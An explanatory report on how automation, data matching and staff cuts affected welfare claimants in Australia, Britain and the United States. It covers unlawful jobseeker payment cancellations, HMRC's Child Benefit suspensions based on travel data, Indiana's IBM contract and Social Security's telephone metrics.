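The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the rules, and Services Australia applies them. DEWR's policy team thought its lawyers knew how the automated process worked, and the lawyers thought the policy team understood what the new wording meant. The lawyers later told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that the amendments were never designed to support automated decisions.

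In April 2021, while the bill was still a draft, Services Australia asked for more detail on the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. After a meeting four days later, DEWR wrote that the bill was intended to support existing processes, not to change them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found no evidence that Services Australia raised the matter again.

Quality checks didn't catch the error because both agencies assumed that the automated process was lawful. An employee checking an officer's work would have found that he had followed the process correctly. To find the error, the employee would have had to compare the process with the new law.

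Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on another matter. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice, received a draft in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations in July. The Commonwealth Ombudsman thought DEWR should have acted much sooner after receiving the draft, and concluded that it had left jobseekers to bear the risk. DEWR did not publicly explain the problem until later. In February 2025, Services Australia was still writing to jobseekers that they might lose their payments after another failure, although it had stopped making those cancellations.

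### What a conversation changed, and for whom

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's second investigation, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), examined an earlier stage of the process. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported for people in the penalty zone. After talking to the jobseeker, its officers rejected about 4,900 of them (27%).

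The most common reasons were a medical condition and confusion about the requirement, such as turning up at the wrong time or place. Each accounted for 21% of the rejected reports over a slightly shorter period. In another 7% there had been no failure. These conversations are good evidence that a person with authority can correct a record by asking about it, although the errors had often started with someone at the provider.

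Even these jobseekers had their payments suspended before an officer considered their excuses. In the penalty zone, the system suspended a payment as soon as it received a report of a failure, while people outside the zone first got five business days to respond. A jobseeker in the zone who had been ill could therefore lose access to her rent money while she waited to explain.

In the cases the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined, the outcome of the conversation depended most on whether the jobseeker could argue their case and was willing to tell a stranger about their personal circumstances. Providers' records often contained too little to help someone who couldn't. Between July and September 2024, Services Australia found that 51% of the jobseekers it assessed were not capable of meeting their requirements, usually because they had revealed something new.

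Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people made up 46% of those whose payments the agencies unlawfully cancelled, but about 16% of people using the employment service. Almost a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness. The figures don't show at which step the disparity arose. But an officer using the missing discretion might have spared some people who had no acceptable excuse and could not afford to lose a month's income.

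### Compensation and the return of penalties

DEWR first tried to work out who would have kept their payment if officers had applied the law properly. By December 1, 2025, the government had repaid 604 people a total of A$872,963.80, or about A$1,445 each. People had to claim compensation separately for further losses, such as borrowing costs.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman called this approach unfair because it made people gather old evidence of harm from an error the agencies had made up to three years earlier. DEWR's first letter didn't include the cancellation date. Robodebt had placed a similar but heavier burden on people who needed to find old payslips.

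In December 2025 the government funded a new process for reducing or cancelling payments when jobseekers fail to meet their obligations. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), DEWR promised that human decision-makers would first consider the jobseeker's circumstances, including the risk of homelessness and experience of family violence. DEWR began sending invitations to claim compensation in October 2026, and people who think they qualify can apply without one. It has also consulted on a draft Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards that Parliament required in 2022, but has not yet brought it into force.

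The department has restored some penalties before completing this work. On October 26, 2026, it resumed cancelling payments when people fail to reconnect with employment services within four weeks, and suspending payments when people refuse suitable work. The cancellations that were the main subject of the first investigation remain on hold. In August, the department's secretary, Simon Duggan, said in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that he expected them to resume in the first quarter of 2027, once safeguards were in place.

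The Antipoverty Centre reports in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026) that the agencies cancelled more than 80,000 payments in one year under the rules now back in use. It and other groups doubt that the agencies can handle the extra calls. In *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026), the centre says these cancellations can still happen without human oversight. The government has promised human involvement in "key parts" of the process and discretion where the law requires it, which leaves room for automation elsewhere. The centre campaigns against the penalties, but its concern about calls is practical, because a jobseeker who can't get through within four weeks may lose her payment even if she has a good reason.

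Getting a decision reviewed can take many months. *An Australian's Struggle for Support in a System Primed to Punish* (O'Donovan, 2026) describes a man whose jobseeker payment the agency granted in July 2025 and cancelled two days later because he had not agreed to a plan for finding work. A tribunal decided his case almost a year after the cancellation.

### What a well-informed employee could have corrected

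An employee reviewing the shop assistant's Robodebt notice would have needed only to find out when she earned the A$13,000. With her payslips or a reply from her old employer, he could have cancelled the A$2,600 debt without making an exception. Software could have made the same correction if it had asked for the dates and used them. The 2016 system mainly did arithmetic, but a current AI model could also read bank statements and ask sensible questions about them.

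If the payslips were gone, neither of them could have learned more about her job. An employee who knew the law would have said that the department had no proof of a debt. But to act on this, he needed permission to reject averaging, and management had built the scheme around it. An employee who defied his instructions could have protected only the people whose cases reached him. To protect everyone, an official with authority over the scheme had to stop it and give up the savings the government had already included in its budget.

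The officer in the jobseekers' cases usually had a chance to learn the relevant facts. If he knew about the 2022 amendment, he could see that a woman who came to her appointment a few hours late should not lose four weeks' income, even though she had no excuse. But the system only let him accept an excuse he didn't believe or record the failure and trigger the cancellation. He needed a third option and training in when to use it.

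Saving money is a less convincing motive here than in Robodebt. Repayments came to less than A$1 million by December 2025, and the agencies seem to have misunderstood their own amendment rather than deliberately ignored it to save money. They could have fixed the software cheaply in 2022 if somebody had pursued the question about "must" until it was answered.

Software might also be able to weigh a jobseeker's circumstances, but in 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman noted that Australian courts had not settled whether a person must exercise every such discretion. He advised agencies to get independent legal advice before automating one. If human officers take over these decisions in 2027 as planned, DEWR could publish how often they let a jobseeker keep her payment despite finding that she has no excuse, which the old software never did.

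## Child benefit stopped on travel records in Britain

About 6.9 million British families receive Child Benefit, which pays £27.05 a week for a first child and £17.90 for each further one. Between August and October 2025, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority that pays it, suspended the benefit for 23,794 families because airline records suggested they had moved abroad. HMRC's chief executive told Parliament in a September 2026 letter that about 14,400 of these families were entitled to it after all (Marks, 2026). HMRC could have cleared thousands of them by checking wage records it already held.

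### Why a missing return looked like emigration

Parents generally have to live in the United Kingdom to receive Child Benefit. HMRC may accept a claim for a newborn and then have no contact with the family until the child turns 16, so it can go on paying people who emigrated years ago. HMRC originally estimated that these payments cost between £10 million and £30 million a year, according to *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog.

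In a 2024 pilot, HMRC gave the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, the names, birth dates, addresses and National Insurance numbers of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office matched these against airline data and sent back the names of those who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. An absence of more than eight weeks normally ends a family's entitlement, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*.

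Airlines supply passengers' details before the journey, so the data can show a departure for somebody who never left. Britain does not collect border control data when people leave, and the systems the Home Office uses for sharing data did not hold its records of people entering. Absences therefore had to be inferred from an outbound flight with no later flight home. That pattern fits a parent who has emigrated, but also one who came home by ferry or whose return is missing from the airline data. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* describes a woman who lost her benefit over a flight she didn't board because her child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate.

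Families in Northern Ireland were especially exposed to this error. Suppose a family from Newry, near the Irish border, flies from Belfast to Spain, flies back to Dublin and drives home. The British data include the flight out of Belfast but not the return, because the family lands in another country and nobody records the drive across the open border. Such trips are ordinary. A Northern Irish politician quoted in The Irish Times' *Northern Irish parents have child support payments frozen in error* (2025) points out that many residents live closer to Dublin Airport than to Belfast International. HMRC investigated 826 families in Northern Ireland and found that 744 (90%) were eligible.

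### The employment check that HMRC dropped

The Home Office had advised HMRC that travel data alone could not establish where somebody lived, so experienced staff in the pilot looked up each parent in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct tax from wages. If a parent still had a job in Britain during or after the supposed absence, HMRC dropped the case and kept paying. This removed 527 of the 4,183 cases. HMRC opened enquiries into the other 3,656 and judged the parent ineligible in 61% of them.

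At a workshop in May 2025, staff working on the scheme decided to move the PAYE check to the end of the enquiry. HMRC had planned to use experienced staff from another benefit, but they were not available in time. HMRC thought the check was too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. A proper check meant interpreting gaps in pay, occupational pensions and jobs with international employers.

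The next month, HMRC asked a cross-government board to approve wider use of the travel data, based on the pilot's results. It did not tell the board about the change, which it regarded as an internal matter, and the rules did not require it to. The board therefore approved the expansion based on a pilot that had included an early employment check, which HMRC then left out of the expanded scheme. An internal audit later found that no senior official had been responsible for the whole scheme and that staff had made important decisions without enough scrutiny.

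HMRC also lengthened the search period by accident. The pilot had looked for absences in the previous 12 months, but the 2025 data went back five years, which HMRC noticed only after the search had started. A longer period makes the software more likely to flag an old trip, including one from before the child was born.

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making, because employees made the decisions to suspend payments. Even if employees made each decision, without the PAYE check they had little evidence besides the match. Even with good judgement, they couldn't tell from one outbound flight whether a family was living in Spain or had returned to Newry. An automated check of the parent's wages would have been more useful than a review by an employee who didn't check them.

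### Stopping the money before asking

HMRC suspended the benefit as soon as it opened an enquiry, and gave parents a month to prove that they lived in Britain. It asked for return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary from the family doctor. Parents who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) got a 14-page form with 73 questions, 27 of them about their partner. HMRC believes these parents were the majority. HMRC had lengthened the form to work out who was still entitled under the Brexit withdrawal agreement, but sent it to travellers of every nationality without testing it.

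HMRC's mistakes meant that some of this evidence could not exist. A mother who never boarded her flight, for example, has no return journey to document. Before the expansion, HMRC had predicted only a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible parents. As in Australia's Robodebt scheme, people had to disprove something the government had inferred from incomplete data.

HMRC had a reason to stop the money first, since most of the families it investigated in the pilot were ineligible. In an internal report obtained by The Detail, officials also argued that a suspension would push parents to get in touch and show that they were entitled to the money. The suspensions probably did push parents to respond, but a letter warning that payments would be suspended in a month would also have prompted many people to reply.

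Waiting would have cost HMRC little. At 2026 rates, a month of Child Benefit is about £117 for one child and £195 for two. Paying 9,300 ineligible families for one more month would cost between £1.1 million and £1.8 million if they had one or two children each. HMRC estimates that the 2025 enquiries saved £60 million, so it would have lost at most about 3% of the savings. It could also have tried to recover the extra payments later.

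### Correcting the mistakes by phone

HMRC realised around mid-October that it had to act, as calls from parents increased and MPs and journalists took up their cases. Yet in the week beginning October 20 it opened 5,240 enquiries, more than in any other week. It stopped opening them at the end of the month.

HMRC then trained the new staff to do a simpler version of the PAYE check. By mid-November it had automatically restored 5,327 families' payments this way. It also set up a dedicated team and let parents confirm their eligibility by phone, without sending documents. By then HMRC had settled the cases of about three quarters of the families it eventually found eligible, rising to 93% by the end of December. Reaching a human worked for these parents because the employee could ask what had happened and the department was willing to accept the answer.

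HMRC may have been too willing to accept that families were eligible. By April 2026 it had found 38% of the 2025 cases ineligible, compared with 54% in the pilot, and it thinks the phone calls explain the difference. At the pilot's rate, about 12,800 families would have been ineligible, some 3,500 more than HMRC found. But the late PAYE check also cleared 22% of cases, compared with 13% for the pilot's check. The new matches may have included more eligible families to begin with, or the simpler check may have been too generous. The figures don't show which explanation is right.

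HMRC may also have counted some eligible parents as ineligible because they did not reply. It ended payments to parents who did not respond, and closed most of the ineligible cases in January and February 2026, after extending the deadline. Many of those who never answered had probably emigrated, but others may have missed the letter or given up on the form.

Earlier figures made the scheme look much worse. The Detail reported that by the end of December HMRC had found more than 17,000 families eligible and only 1,019 ineligible. In March 2026 HMRC said it had mistakenly included cases in which it never opened an enquiry, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The corrected December figure for eligible families was about 12,800. By July 27, 2026, HMRC had closed about 23,700 cases and found 61% of the families eligible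 and 39% ineligible.

### An early check or a later appeal

HMRC cleared 5,327 families by checking PAYE records, about 37% of all those found eligible. If it had done this check in August, these families would not have lost a payment or received a form.

The other 9,000 or so families needed a check other than PAYE, which does not cover self-employed people, and a parent at home with a baby may have no wages to find. Better travel data would have cleared some of these families, and the simplest check for the rest was to ask them before stopping the payments. A parent can explain in one phone call that she flew home through Dublin, and HMRC can ask for a bank statement if it doubts her.

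Formal appeals changed far fewer results. A parent whose benefit HMRC has ended can ask it to review the decision, which is called a "mandatory reconsideration". The number of families counted as ineligible fell by only about 300 between February and July 2026, apparently mostly because of these reconsiderations. HMRC had already cleared most of the eligible families before they needed to appeal, so the comparison is not a fair one. Even a successful appeal could only have returned money that the family had already spent months without.

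HMRC could also have discovered the problem before it affected so many people. It opened about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks, then expanded rapidly from mid-September. Before that expansion, an experienced officer could have picked 100 of those families at random and looked them up in PAYE. If they resembled the later cases, the officer would have found that about 22 had a job in Britain.

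The Home Office's matching in 2025 could not recognise an ordinary trip home through Dublin, mainly because the airline data it used did not show such trips. Looking up somebody's wages required no advance in AI. HMRC's incentives seem more important. It had forecast gross savings of £366 million over five years, with a return of about £14 for every £1 spent. It tracked the losses it had prevented but had no target for how it treated claimants, and it could not tell the auditors how long eligible families had waited for their money on average.

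### Apologies, changes and inquiries

HMRC first apologised to what it called "a small number of customers in Northern Ireland", and in November 2025 its chief executive apologised to Parliament's Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises the department. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, called HMRC's approach "cavalier" and said it had made a "costly error" by dropping the checks, according to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*. *Benefit suspensions may have breached privacy law* (O'Carroll, 2025) reports that the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, also contacted HMRC, and that legal experts thought the suspensions may have been unlawful.

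Parents could claim compensation if they showed financial loss or distress. By April 2026 HMRC had paid 51 of them a total of £3,200, an average of about £63 each. It told the auditors that complaints and compensation had remained low. The low numbers are weak evidence that few families suffered, because a parent who has just fought to get her benefit back may not want to start another claim over a few weeks' delay.

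HMRC began opening enquiries again in March 2026, at first only 50 a week. Staff now check PAYE records before contacting anyone, and parents get at least a month to answer before HMRC suspends a payment. The letter asks for travel documents and bank statements, which parents have been able to upload since April. The travel data now include ferries and the Channel Tunnel, and HMRC leaves out Northern Irish families who travelled to Ireland.

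By July 27 it had opened almost 4,100 of these new enquiries and closed about 650, finding the family ineligible in almost half of those it closed. That share could still change considerably. In the 2025 cases, ineligible families made up 8% of those closed by December and 41% of those closed by February, because their cases took longer.

Marks now expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million forecast in 2024. To make up some of the difference, HMRC is considering looking further back for absences. It promises not to investigate trips that ended before the family claimed the benefit, and not to investigate anyone again for the same suspected absence. It also intends to implement all the auditors' recommendations, which include measuring how claimants fare as well as how much the scheme saves. The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026)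 announced a separate parliamentary inquiry, with written evidence due by July 3.

### HMRC's telephone service

MPs were already concerned about how hard it was to phone HMRC. At a January 2026 hearing (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026), Harriett Baldwin told Marks that his predecessor had liked to shut phone lines at short notice to try to force people online. Marks replied that he had no plans to close any lines for that purpose. He said about 80% of HMRC's customer contacts were digital and that he wanted to reach 90% by 2030. The average time to answer a call had fallen to 13 minutes, from 22 a year earlier.

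HMRC's telephone service seems to have improved. It met its targets in 2025–26 for the first time since 2017–18, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on HMRC Annual Report and Accounts 2026* (2026). By the end of March 2026, advisers were handling 99.4% of attempts to reach them about Child Benefit, up from about 92% the previous April. HMRC's *Child Services Consultation Minutes* (2026) attribute this to hiring more advisers. Callers can still wait longer at busy times, as a minister acknowledged in Parallel Parliament's *Revenue and Customs* (2026).

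A high answer rate doesn't show whether callers got their problems solved. HMRC took more than 2 million calls about Child Benefit in 2025–26, and only about 22,500 came from families in the 2025 enquiries. If advisers had answered all 22,500 and helped nobody, the answer rate would still have been high. The decision in the autumn to let staff confirm eligibility over the phone was what helped parents whose payments had been suspended.

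HMRC also has to find £886 million of efficiency savings by 2028–29, according to the National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26* (2026). That is about 15% of its planned spending, a larger share than any other department has to find. Moving simple requests online can help it save money and give advisers more time for difficult calls. Dropping the PAYE check had the opposite effect. HMRC dropped it because it was short of experienced staff, but then had to answer almost one phone call for every family whose payments it suspended.

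## Replacing caseworkers and local offices in the United States

HMRC still had employees who could restore a family's Child Benefit once it allowed them to. From 2007, Indiana replaced the local caseworkers who helped people claim benefits with websites and call centres, under a contract with IBM. Because it did this in only some counties, economists could measure how many people lost benefits as a result.

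### Indiana's caseworkers and IBM's queue

Under the old system, each Indiana caseworker had a fixed list of families, met them at the county welfare office and guided them through their applications. Governor Mitch Daniels said the system was full of errors and fraud, though Indiana's error rate for food aid was only slightly above the national average, and lower than in neighbouring Ohio and Michigan. State officials also worried that personal relationships between caseworkers and recipients made fraud easier. One caseworker had conspired with members of an Indianapolis church to steal $62,000.

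In December 2006 Indiana gave IBM a ten-year contract worth $1.3 billion. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) reports that the state expected the new system to lower administrative costs, reduce fraud and make it easier to apply. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres. Software divided each case into tasks and put them in a queue for whichever worker was free, so callers spoke to a different person each time. The state still made the final decision on eligibility.

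IBM's system was much simpler than current AI, and people still answered the phones, but clients no longer had someone who knew their case. The call centres soon left tens of thousands of calls unanswered. IBM also required existing clients to resubmit documents that the county offices held only on paper, and one missing document could be enough for a refusal. About 11,000 documents were waiting for processing in December 2007, and by early 2009 IBM had lost nearly 283,000. Refusal notices didn't identify the mistake the client had supposedly made.

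One woman missed an interview about renewing her benefits because she was in hospital with terminal cancer. She phoned the call centre to explain but lost them anyway. The Nation reports that operators told Dionna McGairk, who is deaf, to get somebody to help her with a telephone interview. She could answer the questions herself through a relay service, but the operators didn't know what that was.

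A caseworker who knew either woman would probably have understood the problem at once. A current AI model could understand it too, and could have read the missing documents much faster than IBM's staff. But some workers who had fallen behind recommended refusing applications early because this made their work look more punctual, and better software would not have removed that incentive. Refused applicants then had to reapply or appeal, either of which could take months.

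### Comparing the counties

The Nation reports that more than a million Indiana residents had lost or been refused benefits by 2009, and that refusals had risen 54% from the previous three years. These figures don't show how much harm the new system did, because a recession had begun and more people were applying.

Wu and Meyer could separate the two because Indiana introduced the system in stages. It began with 12 mostly rural counties in October 2007, then added 27 in March 2008 and another 20 that May. In January 2009 it halted the expansion because the system was performing badly. The other 33 counties, including the one that contains Indianapolis, kept their caseworkers.

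The researchers compared changes in the two groups of counties, a method called *difference-in-differences*. In an invented example, each group starts with 1,000 people on food aid. A year later there are 1,200 in the counties that kept caseworkers and 1,020 in the counties that lost them. Enrolment has risen in both, but the second group has 15% fewer recipients than if it had grown like the first.

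This comparison works only if the two groups of counties would have changed in the same way without the new system. Indiana did not choose the counties at random, and those that got IBM's system were poorer and more rural. But food aid enrolment in the two groups had moved together for 18 years, and their unemployment rates continued to follow similar trends during the recession. Wu and Meyer left out Indiana's two most populous counties because they were too different from the rest. They also found almost no effect on enrolment in Social Security and Medicare, which IBM didn't handle. Adding counties just across the state border to the comparison group gave similar results for food aid. Together, these results are strong evidence that the new system caused the losses.

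The table shows Wu and Meyer's estimates for food aid, cash aid to poor families with children, and Medicaid, which pays medical costs for people on low incomes.

| Programme | How often recipients had to renew | Fall in enrolment after one year | Gap four years after the system ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash aid | Every 6 months | 24% | None |
| Food aid | Every 6 to 12 months | 15% | 3% |
| Medicaid | Every 12 months | 4% | 2% |

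The remaining 3% gap in food aid is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The Medicaid results are also less certain than the others. When Wu and Meyer allowed for other factors that might have affected whole groups of neighbouring counties, they could no longer rule out that the system had no effect on Medicaid.

Cash aid eventually recovered, but the families who lost it did not necessarily get it back. Families can receive cash aid only for a limited time, so most recipients six years later were different people.

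The programmes with the most frequent renewals lost the most people. To test whether this was because cash aid recipients tended to be worse off and found the new system harder to use, Wu and Meyer looked at people who had been receiving all three benefits just before the change. Over the next three years, the new system reduced this group's enrolment in cash aid by 11.5% and in food aid by 4.2%, but barely affected their enrolment in Medicaid. Since these were the same people, the difference must have come mostly from the programmes' procedures. More frequent renewals created more chances for calls to go unanswered or documents to go missing.

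Indiana ended the contract in December 2009, three years into its ten-year term. The state moved eligibility decisions back to local offices and gave people more opportunities to meet a caseworker, but kept some of the modernised system. It sued IBM in 2010, and Indiana courts were still ruling on the dispute in 2018.

### When a Social Security office closes

The Social Security Administration (SSA), the federal agency that wrongly stopped Laura's payments, also has local offices, where employees help people apply for disability benefits. In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) studied what happened when some of these offices closed. They compared areas that had lost an office with areas whose office had not yet closed, using detailed SSA data on closing dates, waiting times and applicants.

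After a local office closed, the number of people receiving disability benefits in the surrounding area fell by 16% and stayed down. The largest effects were on applicants with moderately severe conditions and those with little education. Applications fell by only 10%.

Awards fell by a larger percentage than applications. For example, applications might fall from 100 to 90 after a closure, and awards from 50 to 42. If the ten people who no longer apply account for all eight missing awards, 80% of them would have qualified, compared with 50% of applicants before the closure. Some people may instead have applied without an employee's help, filled in the forms badly and been refused. Either way, the closures mostly kept out people whom the agency would otherwise have accepted.

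Deshpande and Li found that crowding at neighbouring offices seemed to matter more than the longer journey or the loss of information. Automating simple requests could ease the crowding, unless the agency employs fewer people as a result.

### Hassle as a way to choose who gets help

Economists have a respectable argument for making benefits hard to claim. In 1982, Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser proposed that a burdensome application process could direct help to the people who need it most, because people who can earn a lot are less willing to spend time in a queue. An agency often can't observe how much applicants could earn, but it can use their willingness to wait as a sign of need.

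Suppose a benefit is worth $200 and claiming it takes ten hours. Someone who could earn $30 an hour would give up $300 to get it, so she doesn't apply. Someone who could earn $10 an hour gives up only $100, so he does. The queue has picked the right person, although it has also wasted ten hours of his time. Nichols and Zeckhauser argued that better targeting could be worth this waste. (A firm that profits from hassle, by contrast, gains when customers with valid claims give up.)

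Deshpande and Li show that the same reasoning can lead to the opposite result if poorer people find the task harder. If the queue is replaced by a complicated form that takes the first person two hours and the second 30 hours, claiming costs her $60 and him $300, so she applies and he doesn't. A long phone menu or a request for old payslips may work more like the form than the queue.

Indiana provides evidence for both versions. In the counties that lost their caseworkers, people joining food aid had average incomes 8.9% lower than expected from the comparison with other counties, and were more likely to have a disability in the household. This suggests that the new system mostly kept out better-off applicants, as Nichols and Zeckhauser would expect. But people leaving food aid in those counties also had lower incomes, by 7.9%, and more disabilities, so at renewal the system mostly removed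 people in greater need.

Wu and Meyer attribute this to differences between the people applying and the people renewing. They suggest that hassle deters both the least needy, whose time is valuable, and the most needy, who struggle to cope with it. Many first-time applicants are only briefly short of money, while people who renew repeatedly tend to depend on the benefit. Counties with high poverty rates also lost more recipients, particularly of cash aid.

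Some of the people the system kept out were probably ineligible. The share of food aid cases in which Indiana paid too much fell sharply after 2008 compared with the country as a whole. This fits the state's aim of reducing fraud, although the data cover all of Indiana and can't show whether the improvement came from IBM's counties. Accepting a few more wrongful refusals in return for far fewer wrongful payments is harder to defend if, as Wu and Meyer conclude, the wrongful refusals fall mainly on the people who need the money most.

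Under their explanation, hassle can still do harm at the start. The people Deshpande and Li studied were applying for disability benefits, not renewing them, and the hassle kept out people with good claims. A disability application is probably more like the complicated form than the queue, and it is also the sort of task where a patient employee is most useful.

Two other studies of food aid further weaken the argument for hassle. Homonoff and Somerville (2021), in *Program Recertification Costs*, compared households whose renewal interviews fell at different times of the month. The interview date is unrelated to how much a family needs food, but a later date leaves less time to reschedule a missed interview. Households with later dates were more than 20% less likely to renew. Those who failed for this reason lost an average of $600 in benefits over the next year, and a quarter of them stayed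 off food aid for more than a year.

Unrath found that frequent reporting requirements mostly discouraged higher earners and less needy recipients, as the argument predicts. The opposite happened at renewal in Indiana. But he concluded that dropping one of the reports was still worthwhile, because administering it cost more than the better targeting saved. So hassle may be an expensive way to target benefits, even when it drives away the people an agency wants to exclude.

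### Social Security's automated telephone line

The Social Security Administration had 56,645 permanent full-time employees in fiscal year 2024, which ended that September. By April 2026 it had 48,430, about 15% fewer, according to a table it sent to Senator Susan Collins. Field offices lost about 5% of their staff. Over the same period, the agency expanded the automated part of its national 800 number.

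*Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2025) describes how the agency's phone line worked. Callers could use an automated menu for tasks such as checking a claim or ordering a replacement Medicare card, or ask a conversational bot that could answer 74 common questions. During business hours, they could ask for an employee instead. If the expected wait was more than five minutes, the system offered to call them back and kept their place in the queue. It tried to reach each person three times. At the end of the day, the SSA cancelled any callbacks it hadn't got to, so those people had to start again.

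John McGing, a former SSA employee in Maryland, phoned on behalf of his son to ask how to avoid an overpayment, which the agency might later demand back. His question was not among the 74. He says in KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* that the bot kept giving him standard answers to other questions and ignored the keys he pressed. It eventually malfunctioned and put him through to an employee. Marcela Escobar-Alava, the agency's chief information officer under President Biden, said her team had worked on a similar bot but wanted to clean up the policy information it relied on before releasing the bot.

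A current model could discuss the rules on overpayments in detail, but it could not prevent an overpayment without permission to change the son's record. A bank's bot that cannot issue refunds is limited in the same way.

Other automated checks created more work for employees. In April 2025 the agency began checking benefit claims made by phone with an anti-fraud program. According to a letter from senators published by the Senate Finance Committee, the program flagged two of more than 110,000 claims as potentially fraudulent and slowed processing by 25%, and the agency soon dropped it.

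That month the SSA also introduced an automated check on changes to recipients' bank details. Anyone it flagged had to prove their identity in person. The agency expected this to affect about 5.8 million people and cost nearly $1.2 billion, mostly for staff time. Christopher Hensley, a financial adviser in Houston, told KFF Health News about a client whose payments stopped after her bank changed its routing number and the agency flagged her account for fraud. She borrowed money from her family and travelled 30 minutes to the nearest office. The office could fix the problem, but the agency needs more office staff if software sends more people there.

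### How the agency counts a wait

The SSA's main measure of its telephone service is the *average speed of answer*, the average time callers spend on hold before they speak to an employee. If a caller accepts the first offer of a callback, the agency counts her wait as zero, no matter how long she waits for the call.

Suppose three callers each hold for 20 minutes, and seven accept a callback and each wait an hour. If callbacks count as zero wait, the average speed of answer is six minutes, but the ten callers waited an average of 48 minutes to speak to someone.

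The difference is just as large in the agency's real figures. In fiscal year 2025, the average speed of answer was 15 minutes. Employees spoke to 9.3 million callers who had stayed on hold and 23.8 million whom the system had called back after an average of almost 109 minutes. Combined, these waits average roughly an hour and a half before a caller spoke to an employee. A June 2025 survey by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) found a similar average wait of nearly an hour and 45 minutes.

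Waiting for a callback is still much better than waiting on hold, because the caller can cook dinner or go to work. But she may be unable to answer when her turn comes. Once she has accepted a callback, the agency doesn't tell her how long she will wait, and in 2025 it did not record whether it called people within the time it had first estimated.

Service improved during the year. By September 2025, people who stayed on hold waited 19 minutes on average, down from 100 minutes in January, and the average callback took about an hour instead of two and a half. Much of the improvement came in July, when the SSA began assigning about 1,000 field office employees a day to the 800 number. The average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July. The agency told CNN that it had at least halved all types of wait that month when it moved the workers, according to KVIA. The July gain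 seems to have come largely from having more people answer the phone.

### Handled, resolved or abandoned

The waiting times leave out everyone who never got through. The inspector general's figures for fiscal year 2025 show how the calls ended:

| Result | Calls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Automation handled the call | 35 million | 37% |
| An employee handled the call | 33 million | 35% |
| The caller hung up or the callback failed | 23 million | 25% |
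| The caller got a busy message | 3 million | 3% |

These are calls, not people, and somebody who tried five times before getting through would appear in the table five times.

The agency's count of calls handled by automation is probably too high, because until April 2025 it counted each automated response as a separate call. A caller who asked about a lost card and then about office hours counted twice. Later figures suggest that this made a large difference. Automation on the 800 number served 24.7 million callers between October 2024 and April 2025, but only 13.2 million in the same months a year later.

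The Social Security Administration's *Social Security Delivers Faster Service to More People* (2025) gives a much higher figure, reporting that nearly 90% of callers use its automated services. Commissioner Frank Bisignano said the vast majority of calls were handled either by automation or by an employee calling back. A figure that includes callbacks is a poor measure of how many people the bot helped, because an employee still does the work in a callback.

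Like a bank's deflection rate, the 37% could include callers who gave up after a wrong answer, so it does not show that people got what they needed. Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the agency how the bot determines that it has answered a caller's questions before it hangs up, according to Common Dreams.

The SSA asks some callers whether it resolved their problem, and in fiscal year 2025, 87% of those who answered said it had done so on first contact. But the agency offered this survey only to people who had spoken to an employee, and collected opinions of its automated services through its website instead. The 87% therefore excludes callers who dealt only with the bot, as well as those who hung up before reaching an employee and were probably less satisfied.

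The inspector general concluded that the agency's published telephone figures were accurate and that its service had improved. Warren had requested the audit, and Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) quotes the criticism that true waits were more than three times as long as Bisignano had claimed. The Social Security Administration (2025) replied that the audit had confirmed its figures and shown that it served 65% more callers than the year before. Both claims about waiting times can be right, because the agency calculated its average correctly but left out most of the time callers spent waiting. The 65% figure is less reliable because it includes the months in which the agency counted some automated calls more than once.

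Bisignano told House members that he had redesigned the agency's statistics page to make waiting times less prominent because they were "discouraging" and might put people off calling. That concern is reasonable if the figures are out of date, but knowing how long each option is likely to take would help people decide whether to accept a callback or drive to an office.

### Faster answers in 2026

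The agency reported even shorter waits in 2026. The average speed of answer was 5.6 minutes for the fiscal year, down from 28 minutes two years earlier, according to *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). Automation handled 40% of calls. In August the Social Security Administration (2026) announced an average of 0.6 minutes for July, down 98% from 34 minutes in fiscal year 2024.

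The 34-minute figure is the average for October 2023 to April 2024, when waits were unusually long. By September 2024, the average had fallen to 12 minutes. A drop from 12 minutes to 0.6 would still be impressive, unless many callers accepted callbacks that the agency counted as zero-minute waits. At a June 2026 hearing, two members of Congress disputed the commissioner's account of the agency's service, according to 401(k) Specialist's *Social Security’s Bisignano Reports ‘Record Low’ Wait Times, Yet Lawmakers Say Different*.

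People could still reach a human after the staff cuts. The table sent to Senator Collins compares October to April in fiscal years 2024 and 2026. Employees on the 800 number served 40% more callers in the later period, while employees answering field office phones served 20% fewer, for a combined increase of about 12%. The 800 number's answer rate rose from 55% to 75%. Visits to field offices fell by 9%, and the average wait there fell from 30 minutes to 21.

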